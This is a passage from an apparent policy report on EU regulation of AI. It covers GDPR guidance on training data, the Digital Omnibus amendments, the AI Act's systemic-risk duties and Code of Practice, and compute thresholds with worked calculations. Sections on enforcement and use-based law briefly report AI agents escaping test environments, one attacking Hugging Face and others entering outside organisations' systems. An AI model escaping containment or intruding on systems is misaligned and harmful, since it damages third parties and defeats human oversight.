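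2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, which means that no less intrusive method would do and that the amount of personal data is proportionate.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on what they could reasonably expect, given where they posted the data, the privacy settings there and whether they even know the data are online.

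If the balancing test goes against the developer, it can add safeguards and repeat the test. The Board suggested skipping websites whose operators refuse automated copying, replacing real names with invented ones, and leaving a gap between collecting data and training on them so that people can object. It did not decide whether any existing chatbot passes the test.

The Board then considered models trained unlawfully. Regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase the data or the model itself. If the same company keeps using a model that still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach affects the lawfulness of the later use. A different company that deploys such a model should first check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. If the developer makes the model anonymous before deployment, the earlier breach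 should not affect its operation. This rewards anonymisation but also lets a developer keep the benefit of unlawful training.

The Board did not analyse impact assessments, data protection by design, automated decisions, the reuse of data for a new purpose or the rules on sensitive data such as health and political opinions. The omission of sensitive data is the most awkward. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data covers an entire bulk collection if it contains even one sensitive item that the collector cannot separate out, unless an exception applies. Text copied from the web almost certainly contains many such items. The Board quoted the ruling but did not explain how a developer could comply with it.

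National regulators must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and courts can draw on it too. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne did so when it accepted Meta's legitimate interest and refused a German consumer group's request to stop the company from training AI on public posts. This was a summary ruling about one company, so it settled little for others, but it showed a court using guidance to work out what a general principle requires.

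### How long it took

The table compares generative AI with three older technologies. It includes joint guidance from the European regulators and the Court's first data protection ruling on how each technology itself works.

| Technology | Wide use | First joint guidance | First ruling of the Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 1998, when Google started | April 2008, after about 10 years | May 2014 (*Google Spain*), after about 16 years |
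| Social networks | September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public | June 2009, after under 3 years | June 2018 (responsibility for Facebook fan pages), after nearly 12 years |
| Automated credit scoring | Late 1990s | October 2017 (draft), after about 20 years | December 2023 (SCHUFA), after about 25 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | May 2024 (preliminary report of a ChatGPT taskforce), after 18 months; December 2024 (opinion), after 2 years | None known after 4 years |

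The starting dates are rough, and four technologies are too few to establish a trend. The entry for social networks also leaves out a well-known 2015 ruling about Facebook because it concerned data transfers to the United States. Still, the differences are large enough that modest changes to the dates or the rulings counted would not erase them. Guidance has taken about two years at best, while the Court has taken more than a decade, partly because it can rule only after someone brings a dispute and the case reaches it.

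Training compute grew rapidly in the meantime, but this did not make the Board's opinion out of date, because none of its tests depends on the size of a model. The delay hurt the people and companies who had to manage without the opinion for two years.

### What counts as personal data

The GDPR has its own threshold, because it applies only to "personal data". In September 2025 the Court changed how regulators apply that threshold, in a case that arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning that they carried no names and only the SRB could link them back to individuals. Some of the people who had commented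 complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared.

*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the judgment. The comments were personal data in the SRB's hands because a personal opinion always relates to the person who holds it. But pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person", and may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify the people behind the codes. The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether that organisation can identify them.

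The European regulators had taken a different view that January, when the EDPB's draft guidelines treated pseudonymised data as personal even if the recipient does not hold the key. The Board has since accepted that whether such data is personal depends on who holds it, and its 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation reflect this. Those guidelines are years overdue. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the Board still had to refer regulators to a Working Party opinion on anonymisation from 2014, two years before the EU adopted the GDPR.

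### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a bill that would amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Commission presented the changes as technical and as keeping the same level of protection. Several of the changes address questions the Board had left open. One would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. Another would let AI developers process some sensitive data despite the general ban on doing so.

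The most disputed change would have written the Court's ruling into the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, even if a potential later recipient could. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026, arguing that the wording went further than the judgment and would shrink the GDPR's scope. The article finds this argument unconvincing.

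The member states did not accept it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed a Council draft that removed both the new definition and a power for the Commission to make rules on pseudonymised data. The position the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition. It adds a separate Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council's position would also replace the national lists of high-risk processing with a single EU list, give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and leave the cookie rule in its own directive.

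The Council's text keeps the article on AI, which critics object to most. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's view that companies would enjoy a presumption in their favour whenever they use personal data for AI. The GDPR now judges processing by its purpose. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, fears that personalised advertising that now needs consent could become lawful if a company uses AI to do it. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the provision more neutrally, as a clarification of the legal bases with safeguards. On either reading, the provision would tie a legal advantage to a technique, which the GDPR's drafters had tried to avoid, and courts would have to decide what counts as AI.

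None of this is law yet. The Parliament had not adopted its position by late October 2026, and it faces more than 1,000 proposed amendments. In *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, Barczentewicz expects the talks to run into 2027. A companion bill amending the AI Act has already passed.

A smaller change to the GDPR is closer to adoption. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to exempt firms with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping full records of their data processing, as Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises* (2026) reports. The current limit is 250, and obligations would remain for high-risk activities. The change is part of a wider package that still needs the Council's formal approval, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

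### Durable principles or years of uncertainty

On the more favourable of two readings of this record, the GDPR went ten years without an amendment, and its problems came from outside its text. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, attributes them partly to uneven implementation and fragmented enforcement, and warns that reopening the basic rules could weaken people's rights without solving either problem. The Italian case fits this account well.

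On the other reading, the GDPR's durability burdened companies because the hard questions stayed open. Meta delayed its European training for almost a year. Barczentewicz thinks even the Board's new guidance on anonymisation is too vague to give businesses real certainty, and suggests that a stronger power for the Commission to issue binding rules might matter more than redefining personal data.

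Both readings fit most of the same facts, and they disagree mainly about the remedy. AI developers did face uncertainty on the question that mattered most to them, whether they may train on data from the web at all, and neither the Italian proceedings nor the Board's opinion settled it. But the GDPR's general wording was not the only cause. The Board answered Ireland's request in about three months, so for much of the two-year wait no regulator had asked. A law on frontier AI that also used general wording could shorten the wait by requiring its regulator to issue guidance by a fixed date, or whenever a developer asks. It could not count on the courts to settle what the guidance leaves open, since the experience with the GDPR suggests their rulings would come several generations of models too late.

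## General duties filled in by stages: the EU AI Act's codes, guidelines and postponed dates

For the most capable AI models, the EU's AI Act sets general duties and leaves the detail to be set out elsewhere, as the GDPR does. Unlike in data protection law, these duties bind only the few developers whose models carry systemic risk, and much of the detail comes from a voluntary code. The act also uses general wording for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, but the detail for those systems was not ready in time, and legislators postponed the rules.

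### Four duties without a pass mark

Article 55 of the act applies to providers, the companies that develop a model and put it on the EU market. A model can carry systemic risk because it is very capable or because it affects the EU market significantly for other reasons, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. Its provider must then:

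- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrections, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers that release such a model openly have the same duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of all general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, also have lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

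Like the GDPR's article on security, Article 55 uses phrases such as "state of the art" and "adequate" instead of naming a test, a score or a security standard, so the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve. A virology quiz might once have been good evidence of a model's dangers. Now that models work for hours with software tools, a quiz alone would probably not be enough, although nobody has amended the article.

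The act fills in the detail of its general duties through harmonised standards and codes of practice. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and providers that follow them are presumed to comply. Until such a standard exists, a provider can rely on a code of practice.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the act's deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the duties the code explains began to apply. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers, researchers and civil society groups. Later that month the Commission added guidelines on who counts as a provider, including when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes one.

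The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with systemic-risk models. That chapter sets out a procedure for meeting the obligations in Article 55.

A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, which sets out how it will judge and control risks. It must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks that its own model might pose. The framework defines risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory then tests the model, compares the results with the tiers, and decides whether the remaining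 risk is acceptable. If it is not, the signatory has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

Outside evaluators should normally take part in the testing, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The company sends the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, a report explaining why it considers the release justified. After release, it monitors how people use the model. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

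The code is much more precise about procedure than about substance. An outsider can check whether a company reported a theft within five days, but each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a framework it finds too lax, but has no common numerical limit to judge it by.

### What a signature proves

The code is a voluntary way to show compliance and does not replace the law or exempt anyone from it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. In July 2025 Meta said it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign still has all the duties of Article 55 and has to show the Commission by other means that it meets them. The Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive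 more requests for information.

Signing a code carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard. An amendment to the act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states in its preamble that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate, but the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law. In practice, a company that follows the code benefits by knowing in advance what its regulator will look for.

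The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" in the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of member states. That would have been a quick way to apply the code's details to companies that had refused to sign it. Legislators reasoned that a code with such limited legal effect did not need formal approval.

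### The staged dates

The act's rules apply in stages, which the European Commission says lets it use what it learns from the first rules when it applies the later ones. The table includes the changes that legislators made in 2026.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duty to support staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
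| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties; rules on disclosing chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
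| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts |

For a year, the developers of the most capable models had duties that the Commission could not enforce. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Commission's approach that year as very cooperative.

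### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The high-risk rules apply to AI systems according to their use, whatever model is inside them, and are worded generally. For example, a company selling software that sorts job applications must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and train the software on sufficiently representative data. Without a standard, it is hard to know what error rate is low enough. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

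The institutions were late as well. Some products must be certified by an independent body before sale, and national authorities have to approve those bodies first. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendment, reported delays in appointing both the authorities and the certifying bodies. A manufacturer could therefore have been legally required to get a finished product certified when no body was able to certify it.

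The European Parliament and Council gave these delays as the reason for moving the dates. They concluded that the rules could not take effect properly on 2 August 2026 and that keeping the date was not worth the extra cost to companies. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months after it was proposed and six days before the original deadline.

The Digital Omnibus kept the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This is awkward for anyone who expected familiar uses to be easier to regulate than frontier models.

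### Why legislators chose fixed dates

The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on whether companies had enough standards or guidelines to help them. Once it decided that they did, the rules would have begun after a transition period. If it never made that decision, the rules would have begun anyway on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

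Parliament's committees rejected the floating start date in March 2026 by 101 votes to 9. They wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Under the Commission's plan, a company could not have known in 2026 whether its duties would begin in early 2027 or at the end of that year, because the date depended on a later Commission decision. The full Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

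The legislators fixed the start dates at the latest ones the Commission's proposal allowed. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay on offer, while the public lost the chance of an earlier start if the standards were finished quickly. But another delay in writing the standards will not by itself postpone the law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

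That advice is sensible, but the old dates were fixed too. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only bought time, because the act demands too much of high-risk systems. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, legislators will face the same pressure again.

The choice also matters for thresholds. A duty that starts when an outside condition is met can follow events more closely than a date or number in a statute, but someone has to declare that the condition is met, and companies have to plan around that person's judgment.

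### The first use of the enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and order corrections. The Commission can fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler dates them 24 August, and Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, dates them 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on the 26th. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with the copyright rules, mostly because they had not published a summary of their training data. The Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety.

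The safety questions show how an official can make Article 55's general words specific. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The code's safety chapter covers the same subjects. The Commission did not write to some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

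These requests followed incidents over the summer. In July an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, so the EU received information under the reporting duty before the Commission could enforce it.

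Arab48 reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. The Commission had not named the companies, and a request does not mean a company has broken the law. No public decision yet defines "adequate" cybersecurity or a sufficient evaluation, so it is too early to tell whether Article 55 changes what developers do.

The unit that evaluates models is small, with 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An earlier count in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives the AI Office 140 people, 40 of them working on AI safety. The 2026 amendment also gave the office new work, including supervising many AI systems that companies build on their own models. The European Commission estimated that its proposed version of these tasks would need 53 full-time posts, only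 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. In response, legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should give the office adequate resources, but this passage does not create any posts (Council of the European Union, 2026, *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading*).

### Why data protection had an easier start

Several of the GDPR's guidelines appeared only weeks before it took effect in May 2018, much like the AI code, yet the EU did not have to postpone it, probably mainly because companies had already been subject to similar rules for two decades. A business unsure whether its security was good enough could look at what regulators had accepted under the 1995 directive, and its lawyers and data protection officers had often done this work before.

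Article 55 has no such history. Some leading developers had published their own safety frameworks before the code, but there was no agreement on which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much. That is one reason the code asks each company to set its own tiers. A phrase such as "state of the art" is useful when practitioners broadly agree on what it means, but in AI safety they may agree on a list of topics and still disagree about what counts as a satisfactory result.

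Data protection also had its regulators in place, as the national authorities had worked together in the Article 29 Working Party for about 20 years. The AI Office dates from 2024, and some countries had not appointed an authority for the high-risk rules when the deadline approached.

The third advantage was the GDPR's broad coverage, which meant it didn't have to separate companies with duties from companies without. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties are too heavy to impose on every developer, so the act has to make that separation, and it uses a numerical threshold to do so. The general wording of Article 55 keeps the duties up to date, but it doesn't update the test of who has them.

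The model rules' narrow coverage helps in one respect, because the AI Office can talk to each leading developer, whereas a data protection authority deals with every shop and school in its country. The high-risk rules apply to many kinds of company, impose new duties and rely on 27 sets of national authorities. These differences may explain why the model rules started on time and the high-risk rules did not.

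### Would a law on uses be enough?

Some critics would avoid the problem of drawing a line by regulating only what people do with AI. The Commission's first draft took this approach. During the final negotiations in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and proposed codes of conduct for models instead of binding rules.

There is a good case for placing legal duties where the context of use is visible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who uses it. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster. An email filter with access to the sender, the link and the recipients is better placed to stop the fraud.

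A rule on uses also does not depend on a FLOP count. Refusing somebody a loan because of their ethnic origin is unlawful whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a frontier model does it, and progress in AI does not change that. General laws can also be enforced quickly. In January 2026, without needing the AI Act, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, after sexualised fake images made with X's AI tool Grok spread there, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

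The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that existing law offers some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. Its example is a person who cannot find out why an AI system rejected their job application. This example supports better rules on hiring software, which a supporter of use-based law could fully accept, but it does not show that a threshold for models is needed.

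A better reply starts from the harms Article 55 addresses. A law on uses works by deterring users or making them take care. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and another rule will not deter them. The developer can test whether the model gives dangerous help, train it to refuse, and keep thieves from copying it. Companies that build products on the model usually cannot, because they lack access to its training and internal details.

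The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence still. OpenAI's agent carried it out during a test, when no customer was using the agent and no product was on sale, so a law on particular uses of AI would have had little to apply to before the attack. Hacking laws allow punishment or a claim for damages after an intrusion, but they do not require a developer to check beforehand whether its model might escape a test, or to tell a regulator if it does.

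Rules on uses also struggle to keep up with the technology. Legislators had to postpone the high-risk rules, the most use-based part of the AI Act. In 2026 they had to add the ban on sexual images to the act's list of forbidden practices, because the technology had spread since they wrote the list. A list of uses can become outdated, as a numerical threshold can, although it usually takes longer and the gap is easier to see.

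The use-based view seems right for most everyday harms, such as unfair hiring or fraud, and a threshold for frontier models adds little there. The disagreement is about how much weight to give rare, very large harms that start with a model's developer or with a user whom the law cannot deter. Lawmakers who take those harms seriously could avoid a threshold by putting a general duty of care on every developer, but somebody would still have to decide which developers must pay for expensive evaluations and security.

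## The case for a training-compute threshold

Most legislators who have had to choose which developers bear the expensive duties have used a training-compute threshold. Parts of the industry supported the idea early. Pistillo and colleagues recount that in May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and that Microsoft suggested a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

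The fullest defences are the papers by Heim and Koessler and by Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the Institute for Law & AI. Lennart Heim is an author of both, so the papers are not independent. Both propose compute only as a first filter, so the threshold only has to be easy to apply, known early and hard to evade.

### Calculating a training run

A developer can calculate training compute from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use this formula:

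training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

A chip's utilisation is the share of its rated speed that it achieves on average. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips at 35% utilisation. Each chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100.

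1. At full speed, the chips could perform 50,000 × 10^15 = 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
2. At 35% utilisation, they perform 1.75 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
3. Ninety days contain 90 × 86,400 = 7,776,000 seconds.
4. The total is 1.75 × 10^19 × 7,776,000, or about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

This run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its seventh day and the American threshold of 10^26 on its 67th.

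The company knows the number and speed of its chips before it starts and can plan how long the run will last, so utilisation is the main uncertainty. At 25% utilisation, the same run would reach only 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the American threshold. The Commission lets providers use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, if they document their assumptions. An error of that size doesn't matter for a company far above a threshold, but it could put a company close to the threshold on the wrong side.

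The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the model's design: 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (short pieces of text) processed in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token, but many recent models use only some of them. A regulator who also has the hardware records can check one estimate against the other.

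### What counts towards the total

According to the AI Act's preamble, total training compute includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment. The Commission interprets this as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, the large first run on bulk data, and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
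| Generating private synthetic (computer-made) training data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training any models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

The exception for imitation, which developers call distillation, is probably the most important. A company could train a large model with 10^26 FLOP, use that model to train a small one, and leave the large model's training compute out of the small model's total. The company would still have to count the compute used to generate private training data for the small model.

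Training after release also counts toward the threshold. The Commission treats every version that a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the company sells it under a new name. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it, the total passes 10^25 and the company has to notify the Commission.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission thinks few companies reach these limits now.

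California's SB 53 (definitions on the legal research site Counsel Stack) also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications toward its compute threshold. A start-up that slightly adjusts a huge model would probably still have no duties, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. Without that definition, the counting rule could make the start-up the developer of a frontier model.

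Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured only pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time is impractical. They also considered fine-tuning compute too small to matter, at usually about 1% of pre-training compute and rarely more than 14%. Yet they acknowledge that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their figures date from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the legislators' broader count now looks safer.

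### Why supporters prefer compute to better measures

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting unseen data fall in a regular way as developers increase training compute. The model's abilities tend to improve as these errors fall. Scaling laws do not predict which abilities will appear when, and Pistillo and colleagues mention "occasional surprising leaps". This is less of a problem for a first filter, because the possibility of a surprise is a reason to test the largest models.

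Evasion is hard for the same reason. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold generally gets a weaker and less dangerous model. Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress across the field rather than evasion. How gradual that progress has been is now disputed.

A training-compute threshold is also harder to get around than the American supercomputer controls, which buyers could defeat by linking slower machines. Training compute counts the work of every machine, so splitting a run across computing centres or spreading it over a longer period does not change the total.

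Large runs are difficult to hide. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so the 50,000 chips in the example could draw 35 megawatts before cooling. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has its own record of how many ran and for how long. Heim and Koessler point out that the cloud company could confirm the total compute to a regulator without revealing the model's design or data. This check is weaker when the developer owns its data centres, because the only detailed records may be its own.

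Training cost rises with compute, so a compute threshold also keeps small organisations out of scope. The 90-day run uses 108 million chip-hours, which would cost about $216 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. At the same price and utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million, and one of 10^25 FLOP about $16 million. A developer that can afford a $160 million run can afford a set of safety tests. Many more organisations can afford a $16 million run, so the EU's lower threshold depends more on having a way to exempt harmless models.

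Heim and Koessler accept that other measures are closer to what lawmakers care about. These include risk estimates, tested capabilities, and "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in training methods. All are much harder to measure, and most are not available until the model exists. The number of users helps a regulator judge how far harm could spread, but nobody knows it before release. The number of parameters is easy to count but doesn't reflect the amount of training data. The European Commission prefers compute partly because it reflects both in one figure.

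The argument is weaker for laws in which the threshold triggers more than an investigation. The AI Act's duties go beyond notification and tests, though Heim and Koessler consider the act mostly consistent with their view. The duty to reduce risks does fit their view, since how much a provider must do depends on what its assessment finds. The security duty fits less well because it applies whatever the tests show, although it requires only an "adequate" level of protection.

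Compute could matter in law even without a statutory threshold. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts hearing claims for damages could treat it as evidence of whether a harm was foreseeable. A developer that had trained one of the largest models in the world would then find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected dangerous abilities.

### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first legal instrument to use a compute threshold for AI models. Companies had to report to the federal government any current or planned training above 10^26 operations, their measures to protect the model's parameters, and the results of adversarial tests. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters, whatever their owners used them for. By the time President Trump revoked it, state legislators had already copied the threshold.

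California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, defined the models it covered by the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the final version added a cost test of $100 million and a separate category for fine-tuned models, starting at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the cost tests.

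SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. Because the definition counts integer operations, a developer cannot avoid it by switching to chips that use integer arithmetic. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, which make up most AI training today, though Heim and Koessler note that this could change.

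New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use 10^26 as well. South Korea uses the same figure, set by government decree under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. A 2024 draft law by a group of Chinese scholars has a looser test and would cover models that reach a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use.

The American figure is ten times the EU's. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimate, that difference amounts to about 20 months of growth. California's law uses its figure to define a frontier model, so a model above it counts as one even if its developer can prove that it is harmless, while a dangerous model below it does not. Some of the law's heavier duties also depend on the developer's revenue.

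### The EU's rebuttable presumption

The EU's AI Act uses a training-compute threshold only as evidence of capability. Under the act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider can try to disprove this, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

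According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that its model will cross it. Companies reserve chips long before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. The company in the worked example would know from its plans that it would reach 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could not wait until the seventh day of training to start counting the two weeks. It would have to report its estimate to two significant figures and explain its method.

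The provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risk. It might submit test scores, or forecasts if training is not finished, and details of the model's design and data. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission looks for evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The further a model is above 10^25, the harder it is to provide such evidence. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still has risks, which the provider is managing.

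The provider must meet the duties for systemic-risk models while the European Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The first notification is due before training, when a provider has the least evidence about a model's capabilities, but the Commission has said that it may consider information that arrives later.

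Rebuttal could also keep the threshold from going out of date. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the leaders if released in 2023 but far behind them if released in 2026, and the provider of the later model could argue that it does not qualify. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that legislators expected few such cases. If most providers just above the threshold had a good argument, raising the number would be simpler than deciding each case.

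The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data and compute, test results, autonomy and access to tools. They also include its reach in the EU, which the annex presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users have access. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

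The main weakness of a compute threshold is that it misses small but dangerous models. Designation can bring these models under the rules, but officials have to find them through their own tests, the expert panel or complaints, because a provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission unless the model has been designated.

The Commission's public pages show no sign that it has accepted a rebuttal or designated a model below 10^25 FLOP, though both could have happened in confidence. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice from the day after enforcement began, gives no example of either. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but no such list appears to be available. The AI Office must have a working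 list, because it sent extra questions to the providers of these models in August 2026, according to Mätzler. Until it publishes one, outsiders cannot tell whether rebuttals and designations work or whether officials and companies go by the compute number alone.

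## The case for defining duties by tested capability

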